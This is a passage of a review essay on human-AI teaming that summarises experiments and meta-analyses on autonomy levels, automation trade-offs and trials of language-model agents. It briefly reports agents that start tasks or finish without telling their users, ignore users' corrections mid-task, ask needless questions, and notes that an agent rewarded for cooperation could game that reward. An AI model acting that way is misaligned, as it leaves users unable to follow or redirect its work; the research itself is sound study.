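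Accuracy rose by four percentage points and workload fell between the advice and consent conditions, even though people kept the authority to decide. In both conditions the drone gave its opinion and the person had to confirm an answer. The main difference was that under consent the drone's answer was already selected in the menu, so the gain probably came from the change to the menu rather than the higher level of autonomy.

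Veto also gave participants no way to tell which finished classifications needed a second look, because the drones never reported a confidence level. Rebensky and colleagues suggest adding confidence ratings, which would make the drone's work more observable without changing its authority. They have not tested whether participants would then make the corrections they had missed.

### Choosing when to ask

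An agent could decide case by case whether to involve its partner, instead of keeping to one level of autonomy. Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*, using a simulated office where a person and a robot sorted deliveries on opposite sides of a counter. Only the person could pick up documents, and only the robot could pick up the labels for them, so part of the work involved hard interdependence. Either could shelve books or answer the doorbell when a new delivery came.

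Fifty participants each worked with one of five versions of the robot. The first waited for orders. The second asked what to do when it ran out of work or noticed something more urgent. The third proposed an action and waited for approval. The fourth acted and then informed the person. The fifth, adaptive version switched between these behaviours according to the situation. For example, it brought a label if it was confident which colour the person needed and asked if it wasn't. Participants could overrule any version.

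Salikutluk and colleagues conclude that teams performed best with the adaptive robot, but none of the differences in score was significant. Teams averaged 220 points with it and 197 to 211 with the other versions. Its lead over the robot that acted and then informed people equalled about two books in an eight-minute game. Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with these two versions than with the other three. Both could answer the door without asking, so this result favours letting a robot do that.

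The clearest lesson is that busy people leave most of a robot's questions unanswered. The version that asked for instructions displayed 2,181 questions over 30 games, about nine a minute, and participants responded to 27% of them. They were busy with their own work and often didn't notice the questions. They also disliked suggestions about what they should do themselves. When the robot that otherwise acted alone made such suggestions, they responded only 15% of the time. One participant was already on the way to the door when the robot asked for someone to answer it. Several wanted the robot to learn their habits and adapt to them.

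A billing agent that asked an engineer about every file would probably get the same treatment, and the engineer might miss the one question that mattered.

Like the silent agent in the block game, the robot that acted and then informed people made most of its own decisions, but it announced what it was switching to and accepted orders at any time. It had the second-highest average score, with no sign of the decline that Johnson and colleagues predicted for high autonomy. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but this result is what one would expect if the agent's silence, rather than its autonomy, caused the trouble in the block game.

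### Feeling like a team

Autonomy also affects whether people regard a machine as a partner. In *Is it me or is it us* (Müller, Graf and colleagues, 2025), 94 people worked with agents that had no, partial or high autonomy. Participants felt more like part of a team with a partially autonomous agent than with one that had no autonomy. They saw the task as more interdependent, their roles as more distinct, and the agent as more of a team member than a tool.

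Raising autonomy from partial to high made no further difference. Müller and colleagues describe the relationship as an inverted U, but this result fits a plateau just as well. Participants' comments suggested that once an agent had some autonomy, other things mattered more, such as how it collaborated and whether it seemed human. A developer who wants people to treat an agent as a partner therefore gains little by raising its autonomy from partial to high. People's feelings about teamwork don't show whether they work better with the agent.

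### Counting help in a game log

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured cooperation from the players' recorded actions. They used a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it.

Their method translates the log into simple facts, such as "there is an onion on the counter". Each action a then has a list pre(a) of facts that must be true before a player can take it, and a list add(a) of facts that it makes true. An interdependence is an earlier action a₁ by one player and a later action a₂ by the other for which

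add(a₁) ⊆ pre(a₂)

The first player's action creates a condition that the second player's action requires. For example, if a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent later picks it up, the two actions count as one interdependence.

Not all such pairs are useful, since two cooks could just pass an onion back and forth. Biswas and colleagues call an interdependence constructive only if the object ends up as part of the goal, here a served soup, the giver doesn't get it back in the same state, and the receiver hasn't held it in that state before. They also count how often one player creates an opening, such as an onion within reach, and the other fails to use it.

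They applied the measure to four kinds of agent that other researchers had designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. All four had been trained with the team's score as their reward. Students then played with them in two kitchens. In one, the layout forced the players to cooperate (hard interdependence). In the other, either player could make soup alone, so cooperation was optional and any interdependence was soft.

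In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, teams averaged between one and two constructive interdependencies, compared with seven to twelve in the kitchen where the layout forced cooperation. The agents ignored between 70% and 98% of the openings that people gave them. The correlation between score and cooperation was also much weaker, at 0.19 compared with 0.81 in the forced-cooperation kitchen.

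In the forced kitchen, a team cannot make soup without passing things across, so the score and the count of constructive interdependencies have to rise together. In the optional kitchen, the agents cooperated so little that the count hardly varied, so the weak correlation there does not show that cooperation is useless. For all four kinds of agent, the best human team in that kitchen had more constructive interdependencies than the average team, though teams that make more soup also have more chances to help each other.

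Pairing agents with copies of themselves gave a firmer result. In the optional kitchen, the agents COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE averaged about ten constructive interdependencies and HSP fewer than two. Judged by score alone, they would have seemed equally cooperative. Biswas and colleagues then gave each agent a scripted partner that put onions on the counter and relied on the agent to cook them. COLE's score fell to 36, and HSP scored zero because it ignored every onion.

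This is the strongest evidence here that how well an agent finishes a task is a poor predictor of how it will work with someone else. It also suggests that the measure matters when the agent has a partner who depends on it. Otherwise, a developer who only wants soup doesn't need to track how many onions change hands.

In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added the measure to the training reward:

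reward = task reward + α × teaming reward

With α set to 0.3, three of the four training methods produced agents with more constructive interdependencies, and the score stayed about the same. The researchers present this as more cooperation without a loss in performance, but the agents didn't produce more soup either. The researchers have not reported whether people work better with the retrained agents. Rewarding the number of constructive interdependencies is risky because an agent could learn to hand over onions that it should have cooked.

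The measure would also be hard to apply to the billing agent. The measure can handle information as well as objects. In a search-and-rescue example, a firefighter finds a victim, and knowing the location allows a nurse to go there. But the billing agent could have chosen the alternative repair without the engineer's remark about the finance report. The remark only makes that repair the wiser choice. To count this help, an analyst would have to define "a repair that spares the finance report" as a separate action beforehand, which requires knowing about the report.

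### From short games to real work

The experimenters set the agent's autonomy themselves, so these studies, unlike the robotics competition, can show that a change in autonomy caused a change in workload or awareness. The size of these effects at work is much less certain, and could be larger or smaller than in the games.

These experiments probably understate the harm from poor coordination. When both players fetched a red block, they lost half a minute. When the office robot brought the wrong label, people often prepared the document that matched it. By contrast, if a billing agent breaks the finance report, nobody may notice until the end of the month, and by then other work may depend on the faulty change. The games also give people little private knowledge to contribute, because the agent could learn anything a player knows by walking into the next room.

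The games, however, make it easy to stay involved, because participants had set aside the time and were already looking at the screen. An engineer who delegates a repair in the evening and wants to go home would give up far more than a player by staying to watch for announcements. Practice may also favour autonomy. A rule such as "search the nearest room" is easy to learn, so a person who played with the block agent every day might soon predict its actions without messages. It is harder to say whether that would happen with a language-model agent, which may approach the same job differently each time.

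None of these machines could hold a conversation about the work either, so only trials with language-model agents can test what difference that ability makes. With 24 participants, or ten in each condition, most of the experiments could have missed a moderate effect on performance, so it makes sense to pool results across many studies.

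## Pooled results on automation and on human-AI pairs

Researchers have pooled experiments on people and machines in two main ways. Some analyses compare systems that take over more or less of a task, to see how they affect the people who work with them. Others compare a person and an AI working together with each working alone.

### What changes as a machine takes over more

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields. Each compared versions of a system with different degrees of automation. The degree rises when a system takes over a later stage of a task, or does more within a stage. For example, a medical system that diagnoses a patient and recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses.

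Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and by each outcome. They counted two versions as tied on an outcome unless the experiment had found a significant difference between them. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings matched. It is 1 if every increase in automation came with a higher score, −1 if every increase came with a lower one, and 0 if there was no overall trend.

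| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

While the automation worked, more of it improved results and tended to make the job less demanding. But people also tended to know less about what was going on, and they did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

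The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these findings. The averages for workload and situation awareness had borderline statistical significance, even with one-sided tests, and some experiments found the opposite. The method also does not account for the size of each difference. A tau of −0.34 shows that performance after a breakdown usually got worse as automation increased, but not by how much.

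These results do not support the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation. According to Onnasch and colleagues, each increase in automation seemed to improve routine performance and raise the risk after a failure, with no obvious best point in between. The improvement in routine performance also counts against the prediction in the block game that a team's performance would peak and then decline, since that game's agent never failed. However, a measure of overall trend could miss a dip at the highest degrees of automation.

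The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that included both systems that only helped people understand a situation and systems that also helped choose or carry out a response. The average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people informed enough to take over. The billing agent moves from the first kind of system to the second when it picks the repair as well as tracing the double charges. An engineer who no longer compares possible repairs may be less prepared to finish the job.

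The figure of −0.90 needs caution because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. It makes sense for developers to look for problems at the boundary, but two experiments from one research group cannot establish how large those problems are likely to be.

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that dividing work between people and automation can serve either routine performance and workload or awareness and manual skill, but not both. If this trade-off is real, a designer who wants both would have to change something other than the level of automation. Supporters of interdependence would suggest changing what people can see and influence.

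### Licensed operators in a simulated nuclear plant

As Jamieson and Skraaning complained, most of this evidence comes from students, who were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Of the other four, only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. Another, with military personnel planning drone routes, found that routine performance worsened as automation increased.

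Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a test with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through procedures using a computerised system, which the researchers set to one of four degrees of automation. Each crew began by testing the plant's pressure-relief valves, one of which stuck open. That valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and after the reactor shut down automatically. To prevent a loss of coolant, the operators had to realise that they could close a different valve in the same line.

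Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas under the lumberjack effect it would fall. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying predictions from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), three of the four of whom had worked on the 2014 analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection was that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns a failure of the automation that people rely on, but in this experiment a valve failed while the procedure system kept working. In the billing example, the stuck valve corresponds to the fault in the billing software, and a failure of the procedure system would correspond to a bad repair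 by the agent. It would not be surprising if a working helper made it easier to deal with a fault in something else.

They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which compared operators' ratings of how important various plant readings were with experts' ratings. An operator could score well by knowing that a valve's position matters, without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off, and with eight crews it could have missed a real effect. When asked directly, though, the operators gave answers that suggested they felt more out of touch as automation increased.

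Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which made an effect much easier to detect, and again found none on response time or task performance. They also pointed out that the 2014 analysis had accepted indirect signs of poor situation awareness, such as following a machine's wrong advice. They later suggested that the operators may have answered as they did because they were unused to the new automation.

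The extra data largely resolve the complaint about sample size, but not the one about the kind of failure tested. The operators had to step in because the procedure system could not continue until the crew had dealt with the valve, but the system never misled them. The experiment therefore gives developers a reason to doubt that experienced engineers will lose track of a system as students do, though it does not show how well those engineers would cope with an agent that was confidently wrong.

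Studies of car drivers provide some evidence that people watch less when a machine takes over part of a familiar job. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of cars that partly drive themselves. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do something else. This supports one step in the explanation of the lumberjack effect, that people turn their attention elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they handle failures badly.

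For language models, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A commentary, *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), notes that generative AI can automate all four stages of a task at once, from gathering information to acting on it. Researchers established the classic effects with people who had some training in a narrow task, but nearly a billion people now use generative AI, often without such training. The commentary leaves open whether the old effects will persist, intensify or change.

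### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

Research on degrees of automation compares different arrangements of people and machines, but usually does not address whether the person should be there at all. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied that question in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooling 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

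They called it synergy if the pair beat the better of the two. Their measure was Hedges' g, which, apart from a small correction for sample size, is

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the better party alone) / standard deviation

The average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the typical pair scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below whichever party was better alone. Pairs outscored people working alone by 0.64, so the AI did help the people. But on the measures in these experiments, leaving the task to the stronger party would have been better.

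The result depended heavily on which party that was:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better party (g) |
|---|---|
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks, such as classifying an image | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing a text | +0.19 |

The gain for creation tasks was not statistically significant by itself, since it was based on only 34 effects, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was significant.

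Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In both tasks, the person saw the AI's answer before deciding. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

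This is a serious problem for the idea that a capable agent benefits from human involvement. If the billing agent becomes better than its engineers at choosing repairs, an engineer who overrules some of its choices may well lower their average quality. Reviewing the choices would also take the engineer's time, which a comparison of accuracy leaves out.

But the experiments tested a narrow kind of involvement. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each answered the whole question, so the person mainly contributed by choosing between the two answers. This hardly counts as joint activity by Klein and colleagues' standard, because the AI's answer usually did not depend on anything the person did. The engineer's remark about the finance report is a different kind of contribution because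 it gives the agent a fact it lacks.

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, was too wide to show whether such a division helps. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to exclude tasks that one party could not do alone, since these have no solo score for comparison, so the analysis does not cover hard interdependence.

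A single accuracy score can also hide the reason for keeping a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues mention radiology and bail decisions, where a few rare errors may be extremely harmful. A person who catches those errors could be worth keeping even if they slightly lower average accuracy. The same applies to the finance report if a broken one is expensive to fix. The pooled results cannot show how often people catch such errors.

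### The same question with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and the search for studies ended in mid-2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggests that the loss might have been disappearing.

Newer experiments have not supported that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with very little overlap in the studies. In their system, AI agents find papers, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and update the results as new research appears. The figures below come from the system's run of 26 October 2026.

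| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with the person alone (g) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better party alone (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The confidence intervals for the last row overlap, so this isn't evidence that pairs have become worse, but it does show that more capable and conversational AI has not been enough to produce synergy on average. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained significant.

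The comparison with the better party covers much less of the research than the number of papers suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a score for the AI alone. Those 171 came from 54 experiments. Many researchers still test only whether AI helps people, not whether people improve on what the AI does alone. The experiments also lag behind the newest models because only peer-reviewed work was included. If AI alone has improved faster than people's ability to work with it, the loss with current systems could be larger.

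Division of labour looked more promising this time. Pairs in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever party was better alone. One would expect this if each does what it is good at. The result also fits the levels approach well, since designers can assign subtasks in advance without giving either party a way to follow or correct the other's work.

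Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labour may differ in other ways. The automated method may also have introduced errors, though early checks are encouraging. A second AI agreed with 90% of decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers.

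### Explanations and the chance to learn

In the 2024 analysis, pairs did no better when the AI explained its answers or reported its confidence. This is awkward for the interdependence tradition, because both features are meant to help people see what a machine is doing and decide how far to rely on it. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with better results than people achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching benefit over the better of the human or the AI working alone.

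In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave explanations too little chance to work. They re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that the typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

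With explanations but no feedback, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, at −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but it is based on 24 effects and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so it does not establish a gain. There was fairly strong evidence that feedback made a difference when the AI explained itself, but feedback had no clear effect when the AI gave no explanations.

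Explanations plausibly become useful once people have learned which ones to believe. In coactive design terms, seeing an AI's reasons is part of observability, while knowing from experience when those reasons lead to mistakes is closer to predictability. If so, experiments that provide only observability will underestimate what observability and predictability can do together.

Berger and colleagues say their result is a correlation. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and the studies that gave feedback may have had easier tasks or more careful designs. People may also get less feedback at work than a laboratory can provide. For example, the engineer who approved the repair that broke the finance report might approve dozens more repairs before learning that it had caused a problem.

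### Few experiments varied what people could see or influence

The pooled studies mostly measure the effect of dividing work differently between people and machines. Onnasch and colleagues compared systems that took over different amounts of a task, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared people and AI working together with each working alone. Designers make these choices when they set a level of autonomy. Few of the experiments varied how well people could observe, anticipate or redirect the machine while keeping the division of work the same, so the pooled results are a better test of levels of autonomy than of interdependence.

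Studies of observability by itself have had mixed results. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that clearer displays softened the trade-off in their 18 experiments, though they thought they had too few experiments to rule it out. Wickens, however, said in slides for NASA that transparency (letting people see how the automation is working) can reduce the problems that follow a failure.

Rajabiyazdi, who studied automation transparency at the University of Toronto, pooled ten studies of transparent designs and could not conclude that they improve task performance on average. This doesn't show that transparency is ineffective, because ten studies can easily miss a modest benefit, particularly if only some of the displays showed people useful information.

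Skraaning and Jamieson, who questioned the lumberjack effect, found in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) that operators benefited from seeing what the automation of individual plant components was doing. They could not repeat the finding with automation that carried out procedures, and they advised caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that works like an agent. The billing agent resembles the procedure automation much more than it resembles component automation such as an automatic valve.

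A supporter of interdependence could reply that a display alone gives operators only observability, and that they also need to be able to act on what they see. This reply is consistent with the theory but needs its own test, because none of these pooled analyses reports a separate result for letting people redirect a machine partway through its work.

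## Controlled trials of people working with language-model agents

Trials with language-model agents come closer to that test, because a person can redirect such an agent partway through a job in ordinary words. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents working alone with agents that had a partner. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. The agent and its partner could each act at any time in a shared workspace, such as a text editor, and could send each other messages.

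Ninety-nine people worked with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They preferred the joint result to what an agent produced alone from the same request in 86% of the trip plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related-work sections, with 50 cases of each.

These margins are large, but the users judged the results themselves and may have favoured work they helped produce. The win rates also leave out the time users spent. The lone agent saw only the opening request, so a longer request might have produced some of the gain without collaboration.

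Shao and colleagues also ran the comparison with a simulated partner, a second copy of GPT-4o that played the user and held facts and preferences the agent lacked. Each run had a limit of 30 steps. The table shows two of the four models they tested, in the version that decides at each point whether to act, send a message or wait. Quality scores range from 0 to 1 and cover only the jobs the agent finished.

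| Task and model | Finished alone | Finished with partner | Quality alone | Quality with partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip, GPT-4o | 87% | 74% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Trip, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 94% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Related work, GPT-4o | 96% | 97% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Related work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Data analysis, GPT-4o | 99% | 89% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Data analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 95% | 0.36 | 0.37 |

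Agents with a simulated partner usually did better work but finished fewer jobs. If an unfinished job counts as zero, the partner raised the average score in only five of the twelve combinations of model and task, and lowered it for all four models on data analysis. Real people working with agents finished every job because they kept the work moving, so the simulated partner and the step limit probably caused some of the unfinished jobs.

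All four models are now old. A current model would surely plan a better trip on its own, but someone would still have to tell it that a traveller dislikes museums. The gain from a human partner should therefore last longest where it depends on something only that partner knows.

### Seeing and changing the plan

*Cocoa* (2024) reports a lab study of sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in computer science. They worked on unfinished questions from their own projects with an agent that ran on GPT-4o and could search millions of papers. In one condition they used an ordinary chat window. In the other, the agent wrote its plan into the researcher's document as a list of steps, and the researcher could edit a step, take it over, or correct its output before the next step used it.

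The study kept the agent and its tools the same in both conditions and varied what people could see and influence. It did not test the effects of seeing and influencing separately.

Participants found the agent easier to steer with the shared plan. Their median rating was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for chat, and nobody rated the plan lower (p = 0.005). With the plan, they spent 34% of the session inspecting output, compared with 54% for chat, and 15% correcting it, compared with 3%. But they did not rate the results as more useful, with a median of 3.5 in both conditions. A study of sixteen people could easily miss a moderate gain, and only the participants judged the quality of the work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that giving people more control over an agent improves what it produces.

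Some participants ran the plan one step at a time so an early mistake would not spread. Others let the whole plan run while they thought about something else, since they could fix a step later. Both choices seem reasonable. Letting the whole plan run does little harm when steps are easy to redo, but an engineer would want the billing agent to stop before it changes a live table.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a study in which Microsoft researchers watched twelve people use a web-browsing agent with a similar editable plan. Each person ran three jobs at once, such as ordering a pizza and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save money. Seven edited plans before the agent started, usually to add a preference. The study had no comparison condition, so it can't show that the plans improved the results.

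It does show that letting users watch an agent work may achieve little when they are busy. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway. Another said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". A stronger model would make fewer such errors, but users might then check its work even less often.

### Asking at the right moment

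If people won't watch the agent, it has to judge when to ask them for help. *Magentic-UI* tested this with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. Running on GPT-4o, the system answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. It asked that user for help in only 10% of the tasks, about once in each.

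Most of the 21.6-point gain could come from answers the simulated user supplied, rather than from the agent's few questions. The simulated user gave the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, whenever the agent had none, and it also commented on the agent's plan beforehand. The experiment mainly shows that a partner who has a worked solution is useful.

The team also tried a simulated user with no special information but a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and the score rose to 42.6%. When o4-mini ran the agents directly, without a user, the system scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions. This rough comparison suggests that a partner whose only advantage is a stronger model adds about as much as giving the agents a better model would. The partner with extra information added something that a change of model might not.

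Participants wanted the agent to stop before paying for something or sending an e-mail, but half thought it needn't ask before putting an item in a shopping basket. Several would have liked it to ask more questions when their request was vague, for instance about their budget for a restaurant. When the agent asked for approval, four wanted a third option besides yes and no, so that they could tell it what to do instead.

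Instructing a model to ask more questions can backfire. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 201 online workers each wrote a document with one of three chat assistants, all based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The first was the ordinary model, the second was instructed to ask questions, and the third was trained to ask when a question would help later in the conversation. Compared with the ordinary model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. It cut time by 15.6% compared with the instructed model, so people took about 6% longer with the instructed model than with the ordinary one. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over".

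Training made the third assistant better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it also led to more needless requests for clarification. On a separate set of questions, the assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the ordinary model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, asked about only 15% of the ambiguous questions, so a more capable model was not necessarily more likely to ask at that time.

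These assistants only chatted and wrote, and did not carry out long tasks with tools. When an agent does such tasks, an unnecessary question probably causes a longer delay, because the person may have gone home. Failing to ask a necessary question can also waste more work, since the agent may work all night on a wrong assumption.

### Interrupting the agent

To isolate the value of letting people step in while the agent works, Shao and colleagues compared their usual arrangement with one in which the person and the agent had to take turns and the screen locked while the agent was acting. Both versions used the same GPT-4o agent. Twenty professional travel planners and twenty data analysts tried the two versions.

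In each group, 70% preferred being free to interrupt, for a total of 28 people out of 40, a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. Satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 out of 5 among travel planners and from 3.55 to 4.25 among data analysts. The quality of the work hardly changed, rising from 0.81 to 0.84 for trips and from 0.79 to 0.81 for data analysis. As in the *Cocoa* study, people clearly valued more influence, but the evidence that it improved their results is weak.

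One reason may be that the agents made poor use of what people told them. Shao and colleagues examined 150 sessions with real users and found communication failures in 65%, such as the agent starting a task without saying so or not reporting that it was done. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation. In one session, it kept hitting the same coding error and neither asked for help at the right point nor used the person's suggestions.

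Ten of the twelve people in the *Magentic-UI* study tried to change the plan while the agent was working, and the agent did not always adapt. One participant said the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". A text box lets the engineer send the billing agent a warning about the finance report, but directability also requires the agent to revise its plan in response. Better models should be able to correct many of these faults without a new interface, and letting people interrupt freely might then improve the work more than it did with GPT-4o.

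### When involvement makes the work slower or worse

Dealing with a person is itself a task that an agent can fail. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this on performance in technical support for mobile phones. A simulated customer has, for example, no mobile data, and some of the repairs require an action on the customer's own phone, such as turning off airplane mode. The paper compares the normal condition, in which the agent has to talk the customer through those actions, with one in which the agent controls everything and works alone from a written description of the problem.

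GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 tasks when working with a customer, 18 percentage points lower than when working alone. The drop for o4-mini was 25 points. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination were a critical bottleneck, separate from reasoning.

The customer in this test contributes no judgement or expertise, only control of the phone. The agent would do better if it controlled the phone directly, so the loss measures how much hard interdependence reduces performance. A designer who can safely give the agent that access should probably do so.

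For stronger models, the drop in score from having to work with a customer has almost disappeared. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 98.9% on the version with a customer. An agent working alone can't score above 100%, so the drop can hardly be large. Agents have had more trouble finding and applying a company's rules. Sierra, the company that developed the benchmark, reported that GPT-5.2 passed only 25.5% of a newer set of tasks that depend on a large store of documents, and that the best result rose only to about 40% when the agent was given the right documents. The best score without that help had reached 37.4% by May 2026, according to Barres (2026).

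The best-known evidence that working with AI can waste time comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly all of them whether AI was allowed. When it was, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

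change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

This trial shows that supervising an unreliable assistant can take more time than the assistant saves. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote. They also reported that the AI did not use unwritten knowledge about the project, the kind an engineer has about the finance report. The trial doesn't show that people slowed an agent down, because it compares people working with and without AI.

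Removing the programmers would not have solved the problem in 2025, because agents working alone also fell short of these projects' standards. In early tests on some of the same projects, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right, but typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) reported the results together with a warning that they are unreliable:

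| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates have intervals that include zero, but they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to join because they would have to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while waiting, so it was hard to tell how long any one task took.

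The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The same programmer found a slowdown believable at the time of the trial, but much less so with later models. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the later data to estimate a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is some evidence that people can identify which tasks are worth giving to an AI, even if they misjudge the size of the benefit.

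Surveys give much larger estimates of AI's benefits than the trials do. In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the trial's result, because it came from different people and concerned value instead of speed. But METR doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported, and its staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, gave the lowest estimates.

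It would be a mistake to cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's agents. Attention is still a problem, though in a different form, because a programmer who directs four agents at once can give each only a quarter of the attention that the 2025 participants gave to one. No trial with a single agent shows how best to divide that attention.

### Training for the rest of the conversation

Jain and Khurana (2026), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, trace failures of collaboration to how developers train models. Developers reward a model for replies that people like, or for answers that a program can check. Jain and Khurana argue that both kinds of reward improve "solitary performance", because neither depends on what the model's partner understands or does next. The resulting models produce answers, while experts reach hard decisions by comparing explanations, noticing where they disagree,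 and revising their goals.

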